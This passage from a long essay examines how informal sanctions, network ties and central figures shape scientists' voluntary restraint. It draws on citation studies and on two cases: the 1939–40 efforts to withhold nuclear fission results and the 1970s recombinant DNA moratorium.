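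These cases suggest splitting *p* into the chance *h* that a contact hears of the offence and the chance *w* that a contact who has heard will withdraw, so that *p* = *h* × *w*. Closure raises *h*. For the Indian professor, *h* must have been close to 1, but *w* was so low that he lost few students. A powerful person's contacts have much to lose by withdrawing, and many of them will find a reason to disbelieve what they hear. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on leading figures to persuade others to follow it, because those figures are the hardest to punish through gossip if they break it.

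In the interviews, scientists described what they believe about gossip and the incidents they remember. These accounts don't show how many people behaved well because they feared gossip, since good behaviour gives colleagues nothing to talk about. Gossip may therefore deter more bad behaviour than the accounts suggest, at least among scientists without much power.

### What offenders lose

Public disgrace is easier to measure than private gossip. The retraction, or formal withdrawal, of a published paper has a date, so researchers can compare how often other scientists cite the author's work before and after it. In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) compared faculty members who had an article retracted with authors who had no retraction. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted articles fell by 10 per cent on average relative to the comparison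 authors. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a reassessment, in which other scientists inferred that the author's work had been mediocre all along.

They also found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones, but only when the retraction was for fraud or other misconduct. This seems to contradict the interviews, in which senior people escaped punishment. The likely explanation is that a retraction is public and comes with a stated reason, so a scientist who cuts ties with a famous colleague does not have to rely on a rumour or be the first to act. If so, researchers who want to restrain the leading people in a field should make the rule explicit and its breaches public.

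A loss of 10 per cent is modest. For the twenty contacts in the invented example, it would be a loss of 2 against a gain of 10, although citations are only a rough measure of what colleagues are worth to a scientist. Heavier losses tend to follow official findings of guilt. About a third of scientists whom the US Office of Research Integrity found guilty of misconduct stopped publishing altogether, according to a study by Redman and Merz summarised in Hussinger and Pellens's *Guilt by association* (2019). This federal office oversees misconduct investigations in research funded by the National Institutes of Health and related agencies. Some of those scientists had also lost access to federal money, so the figure does not measure the effect of informal sanctions alone.

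Studies of fraud probably overstate the penalty a scientist would face for breaking an agreement on restraint. Scientists have a selfish reason to avoid a fraudster's papers, which may be false and could ruin any work built on them. But a forbidden experiment may yield a true and useful result, and a scientist who refuses to cite it gives something up.

An offence that leaves the research sound would provide better evidence. The blog post *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* describes a study of 210 scientists at American research universities who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. The researchers compared citations to articles the accused had published before the allegations with citations to other articles in the same journal issues. Other scientists cited the accused less once the allegations were public, and those closest to the accused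 in the network of co-authors, especially men, cut their citations most. Scientists seem to distance themselves from colleagues whose conduct they condemn, even when it gives them no new reason to doubt the results. It is less certain that they would do the same to a colleague who had published too soon or run a suspended experiment, because many of them might think the colleague had done nothing wrong.

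### Guilt by association

Hussinger and Pellens asked whether misconduct also harms people who had worked with the offender on something else. They used 36 cases that the Office of Research Integrity published between 1993 and 2008, and identified everyone who had written a paper with the offender in the previous five years. They left out anyone who had worked on the tainted publications, and removed all articles written with the offender. The final sample contained 856 innocent collaborators.

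For comparison, Hussinger and Pellens used 1,149 collaborators of scientists who had held similar grants from the same funders and had no part in a misconduct case. They then compared how citations changed in the two groups, which cancels out any general rise or fall in citations. After the findings appeared, the innocent collaborators received 8 to 9 per cent fewer citations than expected from the change in the comparison group.

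The loss is close to the 10 per cent that Azoulay and colleagues found for scientists with retracted papers, though the samples differ too much for a strict comparison. The loss suggests that the scientific community targets its sanctions poorly. Hussinger and Pellens attribute it to stigma by mere association, in which people suffer for a tie they formed before anyone knew of the offence. They point to a study of Hollywood during the anti-communist scare, where actors who had worked with someone later blacklisted were less likely to get film roles.

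The timing may also reflect gossip. The collaborators' citations had already dropped to about 86 per cent of the comparison group's in the year before the office announced its findings. Investigations take about half a year on average, and rumours can start before a complaint reaches the office. But the way Hussinger and Pellens counted citations could also explain part of the drop. They included all the citations an article had collected by late 2014, so most of those counted for an article from the year before a scandal would have come after the scandal.

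If an offence also harms the offender's close colleagues, they have a reason to talk the offender out of it beforehand, but also to keep quiet about it afterwards. Hussinger and Pellens emphasise the second effect and conclude that scientists have very little incentive to report misconduct by their own collaborators. They also cite a survey in which whistleblowers fared worse during the investigation than scientists who were accused and later cleared. The biophysicist He Jiankui told several scientists about his plan to create gene-edited babies before he announced their birth in 2018. They did not expose him, although fear for their own standing may not have been the reason.

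The people most likely to discover a breach often have the most to lose by revealing it. In the model, this lowers *h* for everyone else. Harsher sanctions could make this worse. In one of the game-theory models that Hussinger and Pellens review, heavier punishment for fraud deters some cheats but can also weaken readers' incentive to check for it. Another model implies that scientists in fields where collaboration is common may agree among themselves not to look into results they doubt.

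### Burt's objection to closed networks

In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, the sociologist Ronald Burt (2000) starts, like Coleman, from the idea that social structure can give people an advantage. But Burt is best known for finding that advantage in structural holes, the gaps between people who have no direct tie to one another. Someone who bridges such a gap hears things that neither side would learn from its own members.

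Burt also argued that closed networks distort the gossip on which sanctions depend. Out of politeness, people tend to tell listeners stories that fit what the listeners already seem to think. If Bruno speaks warmly of Alice, Chen will probably mention something to her credit and keep his doubts to himself. Bruno then takes Chen's remarks as independent confirmation, though Chen chose them to match Bruno's opinion. In a closed network this happens repeatedly, so members grow surer of their judgements without learning anything new.

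The calculation in which nine friends raise the chance of hearing about a breach from 0.2 to 0.89 assumes that each friend reports whatever he or she discovers. Echo undermines that assumption, and friends who soften their reports add much less. Echo also favours insiders, because members give someone they like the benefit of the doubt but may need little evidence to condemn someone they already distrust. One British physicist told Vaidyanathan and colleagues that a senior colleague had spread damaging rumours about him, and that others had then stopped working with him.

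In the study of sexual misconduct, the closest co-authors reacted most, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. But those allegations were public, so politeness could not hide them from the co-authors. Echo matters more while a suspicion is still private, and a group that relies on informal sanctions must act at that stage to stop an experiment before it is finished.

### When the group misjudges the danger

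A closed circle can misjudge a hazard much as it can misjudge a person. David's models show how this might happen even if every member is sensible. He considers a researcher who must say whether a scientific claim is reliable before the field has settled the matter. He ranks the possible outcomes for the researcher from best to worst: being right when most colleagues are wrong, being right along with them, being wrong along with them, and being wrong alone.

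Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4, −2 and −6 respectively (again, invented numbers), and let *q* be the probability that the majority will prove right. Agreeing with the majority is worth 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, and dissenting is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 6*q*. Agreeing is better when *q* is above about 0.55. The researcher cannot observe *q*, but David supposes that people estimate it from the share of their own contacts who hold the majority view. A scientist who privately fears an experiment, but finds that seven in ten colleagues see no danger, therefore has reason to say that there is none.

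David then follows how such opinions spread through a whole field with the voter model, which mathematicians first developed for the physics of interacting particles. From time to time, each researcher asks close colleagues what they think and adopts a view at random, with each view's probability equal to its share among those colleagues. In the simplest version everyone ends up agreeing, and the initial division of opinion is the best predictor of the final view. If three in ten researchers began by thinking the danger real, the chance that all of them would come to think so is about 30 per cent, whether or not the danger is real.

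In a later version, David lets researchers' own experiments influence their opinions, which then drift towards the truth. This correction is weakest where restraint matters most, because researchers who suspend an experiment lose what they might have learned from it about the hazard. They can study the hazard in other ways, but someone has to organise that work. The signatories of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA hoped for such work when they asked for a better evaluation of the risks.

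### Withholding in a community that expects disclosure

In David's account, researchers in small circles share unpublished methods and provisional results because this helps them beat rivals outside the circle. Someone who takes this help but persistently withholds knowledge in return risks being found out, and the others may then refuse to share with that person. Informal sanctions among scientists therefore normally punish secrecy and encourage disclosure. A group that wants to keep dangerous findings quiet has to use the same sanctions against people who follow the usual rule of sharing.

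According to David, exclusion from one circle does more damage when every potential colleague elsewhere already knows the custom the offender broke. Scientists learn the duty to share during their training, but an agreement to withhold is new and may be known only to those who made it. A physicist shunned by a few friends for publishing could expect a welcome from almost everyone else. The DNA researchers partly avoided this problem by announcing their moratorium in *Science*, so that anyone who broke it could not easily claim ignorance. Physicists who wanted to keep fission secret could not announce their agreement publicly without drawing attention to what they were hiding.

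Members can, however, talk openly with one another while publishing nothing. David (1997), in *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, separates norms about communication inside a network from norms about who may enter it, and finds that they affect the network's performance differently in the short and the long run. A group that practises restraint would want its members to talk freely with one another, so that breaches come to light. It also has to admit the newcomers who become able to do the work, or they will be outside the reach of its gossip.

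David's 2012 model connects openness with size. Researchers share more readily in a field that settles questions quickly and produces many new ideas, and a field with those qualities also attracts people who might otherwise take jobs elsewhere. As a result, it can settle at either of two stable sizes. At the larger size its members share freely and have more new ideas, while at the smaller they are fewer, more guarded and less inventive. A seemingly minor change of policy can start a decline in a large field that stops only when it reaches the smaller size. (When David writes of "closure" in these models, he means that a field has reached consensus, which is different from Coleman's network closure.)

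David calls the model heuristic, and its simulations do not describe any actual field. If the mechanism is real, a long or broad agreement to withhold results could cause such a decline, because withholding results removes some of what makes membership worthwhile. Restraint might be easier in the smaller field, with fewer people to watch. But researchers who had left for other jobs would still have their skills, and they would care less about their former colleagues' opinions.

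## The authority of leading scientists: the fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Gossip does little to punish leading scientists, but their colleagues listen to them more than to anyone else. Central figures are researchers whose standing and contacts give their word unusual weight in the field. They can vouch for strangers, settle which views count as reasonable, and give others opportunities or deny them.

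This kind of influence was common in nuclear physics between the wars. Weart relates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart’s Interview* (2018) that Frédéric Joliot was an engineer with little research training when one of his teachers, the physicist Paul Langevin, recommended him to Marie Curie's Radium Institute in Paris. Ten years later Joliot shared a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène Curie, and could help other people's careers himself. When he was choosing a team to study fission, his colleague Hans Halban proposed Lew Kowarski, who had worked for a time as Joliot's secretary. By Kowarski's account, Joliot wondered aloud whether they wanted to give Kowarski work that could make his name, and took him on after Halban spoke up for him.

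Central figures also shaped opinion about atomic energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who thought it usable with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Anyone who feared an atomic explosive in those years therefore had to argue against the world's leading nuclear physicist. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, point out that he could also count on the press to spread his remarks widely.

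### What happens to a field when its star dies

The influence of central figures is hard to measure because they also tend to be abler and better funded than their colleagues. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) addresses this problem by examining what happened when that influence ended suddenly with a scientist's death. The study started with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for achievements such as large grants, heavily cited papers, major prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

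Azoulay and colleagues then identified the papers in each star's field. They started with every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the position life scientists give to the head of the laboratory. Around each one they grouped the articles on the most similar topics, using an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never been in contact with the star. This produced 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 articles each at the time of the death. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

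The table shows how the number of papers changed after a star's death, relative to the comparison subfields. Collaborators are people who had written at least one paper with the star, and the counts exclude the star's own papers.

| Papers counted | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1 per cent of papers | +38% |
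| By everyone else, where the star was among the more cited half | +13% |
| By everyone else, where the star was among the less cited half | +4% |

Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. Few of the stars could have blocked these outsiders' grants or papers. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star. The rise also seemed smaller where the star's circle was close-knit, though the difference was not statistically significant.

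A central figure can therefore change what other people work on without giving orders or controlling money. But the effect is smaller than restraint requires. If outsiders published 8.6 per cent more after the star had gone, the star's presence had been keeping away about eight papers in every hundred, and an agreement to withhold a dangerous result has to stop all of them. The outsiders were also avoiding a rival, not heeding a warning. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their findings to other kinds of science, such as physics that depends on very expensive equipment. At most, the study suggests that a leading scientist who wants restraint will have to ask for it. In the winter of 1939 the request came from a physicist with very little standing, without the support of the most prominent physicists.

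### Szilard's attempt in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had neither a job nor a home of his own in 1939. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and had patented his ideas so that he could persuade the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Weart writes that leading British physicists reacted coolly. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, as the versions he then had in mind were. They also suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money, so his attempt to control the knowledge lost him some of the trust he needed.

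News of fission reached Columbia University in New York in January 1939, about three weeks after Enrico Fermi arrived there from Fascist Italy. Fermi recalled in Physics Today's *The Genesis of the Nuclear Energy Project* that physicists at a meeting in Washington later that month discussed it as a source of power "in semi-jocular earnest". He thought it unlikely that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, and when Leo Szilard proposed secrecy he answered "Nuts!" Szilard remembered that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, so his idea of caution was likely to prevail there.

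Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February to explain a cable he might send in a few weeks. Some scientists in New York were wondering whether fission releases neutrons. If it released more than one, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, so perhaps physicists should keep the subject out of print. Nobody had decided anything yet, and Szilard said he would take Joliot's views on secrecy very seriously.

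Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot's team could reasonably infer that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi would publish as soon as he had results. They did not reply to Szilard, and when no cable came they assumed he had dropped the idea. In mid-March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons.

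By then Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but according to Szilard he said that this was a democracy and that he would respect the majority's wish. Szilard and Teller outnumbered him, so he arranged for the journal to delay publication.

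When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which everything depended. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. Fermi was unconvinced but agreed to consult George Pegram, the dean who looked after the Columbia group, who took his time deciding.

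Szilard's friends acted without waiting for him. On 31 March one of them, the Austrian émigré Victor Weisskopf, sent his close friend Halban a telegram to pass on to Joliot. Weisskopf reported that the Americans had agreed to delay their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing until it was clear that publication could do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

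Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac asking him to support Blackett. Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to help. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that a bomb was practical or that physicists could keep important results secret. He still went along with the plan and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject without consulting him, though he apparently did not post it at once. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Within days, a few refugees had won over many of the West's nuclear physicists. The main reply they still needed was from Paris.

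Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless and asked again. Joliot answered that he favoured publishing now. Pegram, who did not know how much support Szilard's friends had gathered, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

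On 7 April the French team sent a new estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April. Badash and colleagues report that on 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. A separate letter from a physicist at Göttingen led the Reich Ministry of Education to set up a conference, which decided on 29 April to obtain all the uranium in Germany. On 26 April a British minister asked other departments to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. These reactions to the April paper support Szilard's view that there was still something worth hiding after March.

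### Whether a more famous name would have persuaded Joliot

The French believed the pact came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of physics at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. His judgement supports the idea that restraint needs authority, and the correspondence fits it. Fermi had written to Joliot, but only as a competitor. Bohr drafted instructions for his own institute, but Weart mentions no letter from him to Paris.

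Bohr may have been the best person to ask. Some years earlier, Joliot and Irène Curie had presented puzzling results at a conference where other physicists dismissed their explanation. Bohr took them aside and urged them to carry on, and the work won them their Nobel Prize.

The organisers relied on friendship instead, and this persuaded Joliot's team to consider their request. The team had left Szilard's letter unanswered, but it discussed Weisskopf's telegram at length and replied within days. Halban could assure the others that Weisskopf was sincere, but not that Fermi would keep silent, and as a junior partner he could not commit the laboratory.

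The French had other reasons to refuse, and a famous scientist's support would have addressed only some of them. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team feared that rivals would publish while they waited, and that they would then struggle to raise money to develop nuclear power. A letter from Fermi could have eased that fear, but it would have done less to address their objection that manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists already understood why fission mattered. The German physicists' understanding became evident in June 1939, when Siegfried Flügge, who worked at a chemistry institute in Berlin, published an article calculating that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently.

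A news agency made matters worse on 16 March, when Science Service described the French discovery as confirming one the Carnegie group had announced on 24 February. In fact the Carnegie group had detected delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit some seconds later and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French therefore thought that the secret was already out and that Americans were getting the credit for the discovery. Szilard corrected the error by cable, but Joliot still refused. Either the news release mattered less than the French telegram implied, or a correction from Szilard carried too little weight.

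Physicists then thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium, and Joliot's French team rightly judged that nobody would build such a bomb for many years, if ever. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

One difficulty with Weart's suggestion is that two of the people whose letter might have persuaded Joliot doubted the danger themselves. If Bohr had written honestly, he would have had to admit that he did not expect a bomb or think the secret would hold. A central figure can get others to take someone else's worry more seriously only if he at least respects it, so authority partly depends on agreement about the danger. Both authority and agreement were weak in the spring of 1939, and the case cannot show that authority alone would have been enough.

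The effect of doubt is easier to see in a case without a pact. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper he had written on the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely.

The events of 1939 also suggest that a central figure has more power to wreck an agreement than to create one. Fermi's consent in March to withhold results covered only one laboratory, but Joliot's refusal in April made everyone else's promises pointless.

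### Why physicists withheld their papers in 1940

Kowarski recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that until about September 1939 his team and Fermi's used each other's published results in "a kind of collaboration by publication". The war ended this on the French side, but American physicists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard finished a long paper on how a nuclear reactor might work and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof.

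Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been studying carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Carbon seemed the only practical choice, and their measurements showed that it absorbed almost no neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Then Pegram, who had judged secrecy hopeless a year earlier, asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi did.

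Fermi had now given way twice without changing his mind, in 1939 when two colleagues outvoted him and in 1940 when his dean overruled him. A leading scientist can therefore practice restraint without believing in it, if he accepts that colleagues or a superior may decide the matter. Joliot led his own team, and neither Szilard nor Weisskopf was in a position to decide for him.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn it into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official effort to withhold such work, when in fact the government had left censorship to the scientists. Turner asked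 the *Physical Review* to delay his paper. He might have done so anyway, but Szilard evidently thought that a hint of official backing would be more persuasive than his own opinion.

Szilard could appeal only to authors whose work he had heard about, so he had no chance to stop a revealing letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. They had observed the production of neptunium from uranium, the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. The letter's publication showed that persuading authors one by one would miss some papers, and protests from the two men's colleagues helped to settle the argument for secrecy.

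Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to close them. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a seat in a division of its National Research Council. At a committee meeting around the start of June he argued for censorship. Some members were sceptical, but the meeting led to a committee on publications, and Breit became chair of its subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative he immediately wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The subcommittee read the papers by post and released the harmless ones. It passed the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers and promised the authors later publication that would protect their claim to have been first. Within a few weeks it controlled everything that American journals printed on fission.

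The Academy's name presumably helped Breit get a hearing from editors who had never met him. His plan also needed far fewer people to cooperate than Szilard's had. In 1939 each laboratory had to promise silence and trust the others to keep their word. In 1940 a handful of editors could stop a paper even if its authors did not know it was dangerous. But these advantages cannot account for the whole difference in outcome, because an academy and editors had been available in 1939 too, and the editor of the *Physical Review* had joined Szilard's plan.

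The war made Breit's task easier in two ways. The French were now silent, so the Americans no longer had to fear that Joliot would print a result while they held theirs back. The war also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Six months earlier the war was already about three months old, but now Germany was winning, and its army was pursuing the remains of the French forces.

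Weart also credits the war, and calls it an extraordinary coincidence that so dangerous a secret appeared just as the war began. Lawrence's letter is direct evidence for this explanation, while the only evidence for the influence of the Academy's name is the order of events. Most likely, the German victories made editors and physicists willing to agree, and Breit's position allowed him to ask them all at once. If so, the authority that mattered in 1940 belonged to a committee, not to the most eminent physicist involved, who had opposed secrecy until his dean stepped in.

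### What the carbon result may have changed

Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurements of carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart writes that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

The wording is suitably cautious. A published figure might have made the Germans doubt their own and look for the reason for the difference. Graphite, the form of carbon used in reactors, contains impurities that are very hard to remove, as Weart told the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and some of them absorb neutrons strongly. But the Germans would then have needed to obtain pure graphite, build a reactor in wartime, recognise the value of plutonium and turn it into a bomb before their defeat. The true odds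 are unknown, but if each step had had an even chance of success, the chance of completing all four would have been about 6 per cent. Weart said in the same interview that German scientists never worked out how little uranium a bomb requires, which suggests that carbon was not their only obstacle.

Even a small chance of a German bomb was a strong reason to keep the figure secret, and the authors gave up little by waiting. But secrecy also disadvantaged the Allies. Halban and Kowarski fled to Britain when France fell, and British scientists adopted their preference for heavy water and their view that carbon was an unlikely choice. Weart thinks the measurement Fermi withheld could have changed the course of the British work as well.

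## The voluntary halt on recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1977

Thirty years after the fission physicists tried to keep results out of print, a group of molecular biologists stopped certain experiments but published freely. They did this in peacetime, with journalists watching. Researchers usually put recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They most often used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a cancer virus might escape and spread among people.

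### Pollack's telephone call

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. She had little experience with animal cells, so Berg wrote to Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, to support her application to his summer course. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz described her plan at the course and Pollack was alarmed. On 28 June he telephoned Berg to object to putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in people.

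Pollack was 31 and Berg was an established professor. Berg at first saw no real danger, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes him as indignant. But he asked other people, including virologists at the NIH, and some thought nobody should go past a certain point until they knew more. That autumn he told Pollack he would postpone the experiment. Mertz had already decided against it, partly because she was uneasy about where genetic engineering might lead.

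Berg changed his mind after consulting people whose judgement he respected, and nobody had threatened him with a penalty. The warning had reached him through a fairly slight tie, between a supervisor and the teacher of a three-week course.

His restraint held back his laboratory's work. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a young Stanford professor, found a much simpler way to join DNA, using an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco. Mertz made hybrids of SV40 and a plasmid that could in theory have multiplied in *E. coli*, but she told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that she had sterilised them. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, then used the method to join plasmids without any tumour virus, and by March 1973 they had bacteria copying the joined DNA. Yi thinks that the pause in Berg's laboratory gave them the chance to do this first.

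The same circle could also press people to take risks. Andrew Lewis, the government scientist with the hybrid viruses, wanted to be careful and was reluctant to share them. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that in August 1971 James Watson, the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, came up to Lewis after a talk, complained that he had not sent samples, and listed ways of forcing him to. Lewis sent them the next month. Watson was enforcing the usual scientific rule of sharing.

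### From the Gordon Conference to the published letter

In June 1973 about 130 scientists attended the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting in New Hampshire whose rules forbid participants from using what they hear without the speaker's permission. By one account, Cohen had made Boyer promise to say nothing about their experiments. Boyer described them anyway, and two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to arrange a discussion of the hazards.

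The chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning, after many people had left. Those still there agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences for an expert committee. According to Peterson, only a slim majority wanted to make the request public. Singer and Söll then polled all the participants by post. The results were similar, with strong support for writing to the Academy and a narrow majority for publishing the letter. *Science* printed it in September. A few votes the other way might have kept the warning private for longer.

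Singer suggested Berg as head of the committee. He had dined at her house in 1970 and discussed the ethics of such research with another guest. On 17 April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). David Baltimore and Richard Roblin arrived ready to call for a moratorium, while others felt it would infringe scientists' right to choose their own experiments. By the end of the day they had agreed on the two types of experiment to halt. They disagreed about ordinary animal DNA, a much larger category, so the published letter asked only for caution there.

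No plasmid specialist had attended the meeting. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson repeats, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. Cohen visited MIT the next day, learned what had happened, and threatened to write a separate letter with Boyer. Berg invited Cohen to sign his. Other Stanford scientists then asked to be included, and Berg added Boyer, Davis and David Hogness. The eleven names on *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* were therefore partly the result of bargaining.

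| Signatory | Place of work | Ties to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Berg | Stanford | Led the committee and chose its members |
| Hogness | Stanford | In Berg's department |
| Davis | Stanford | In Berg's department; published with Berg's student Mertz |
| Cohen | Stanford | Boyer's collaborator |
| Boyer | San Francisco | Cohen's collaborator; supplied Berg's laboratory with its enzyme |
| Watson | Cold Spring Harbor | On an advisory committee with Berg and Zinder |
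| Zinder | Rockefeller University | On the same advisory committee |
| Roblin | Harvard | Had met Berg in another virologist's laboratory in the 1960s |
| Nathans | Johns Hopkins | Chaired the session at which Boyer spoke in 1973 |
| Baltimore | MIT | At Berg's conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973 |
| Weissman | Yale | Chosen by Berg for the MIT meeting |

Most of these ties run through Berg, so the table is better evidence of a central figure than of a group whose members all knew one another. Watson, who had trained under Luria, is the clearest link to the phage group. That group also left the field a meeting place at Cold Spring Harbor, where it had taught its summer course and where Mertz met Pollack.

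The Academy's president, Philip Handler, did not want the report to look like a private letter to colleagues. In late May the group became an official committee of the Academy. Its drafts had dwelt on the signatories' own sacrifice, and Academy reviewers helped turn them into an appeal to all scientists. As in 1940, a small group of acquaintances used an institution's name to reach people outside their circle.

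Some scientists gave up experiments as a result. Baltimore set aside studies of the polio virus. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop plasmid experiments he was already doing, although he disagreed with the letter about the scope of the halt.

### The meeting at Asilomar

The conference to decide what came next opened on 24 February 1975. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg settled the list of scientists after asking the other organisers and the heads of three working groups for names. Baltimore told the participants that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also ruled out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of biological weapons, a limit that critics later attacked.

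The working group on plasmids proposed sorting experiments into six classes, with increasingly strict precautions and a ban on the last class. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which of the group's members had handled germs capable of causing an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Watson then called for ending the moratorium without imposing such restrictions. Singer immediately stood and asked what had changed in six months. A rebuke in front of the field's leaders and the press is a fairly strong informal sanction, but it did not change Watson's mind.

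Two proposals made it easier for participants who still disagreed about how dangerous the work was to agree on the conditions for doing it. One was to rank experiments by estimated risk and match the precautions to the rank, so that people no longer had to choose between stopping everything and allowing everything. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge championed the other, which was to work with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some of the phage specialists stayed up that night to design a safer virus.

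Lewis's working group wanted to allow most experiments with animal viruses under existing rules for tumour viruses. Lewis, who had sent his viruses to Watson under pressure, was alone in disagreeing and wrote a minority report insisting that researchers develop safer carriers first. A day later the group issued a unanimous statement that moved towards his position.

On the third evening, lawyers explained what damages scientists might owe if someone fell ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might take charge of their research. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, writes that the participants resolved to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement.

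Berg preferred an informal consensus to a series of ballots, but Brenner pressed for a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and the participants voted overwhelmingly that it should. Just before lunch Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two signatories of the letter that started the halt, Cohen and Watson. Anderson later said he voted in favour because he had not had time to consider everything and so could not reject it outright. The near-unanimous vote therefore overstates how far the participants agreed.

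### Whether anyone broke the halt

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, an essay with the same title as Fredrickson's, Berg (2004) repeats that everyone observed the moratorium despite widespread consternation about it. Neither Fredrickson nor Yi reports a breach.

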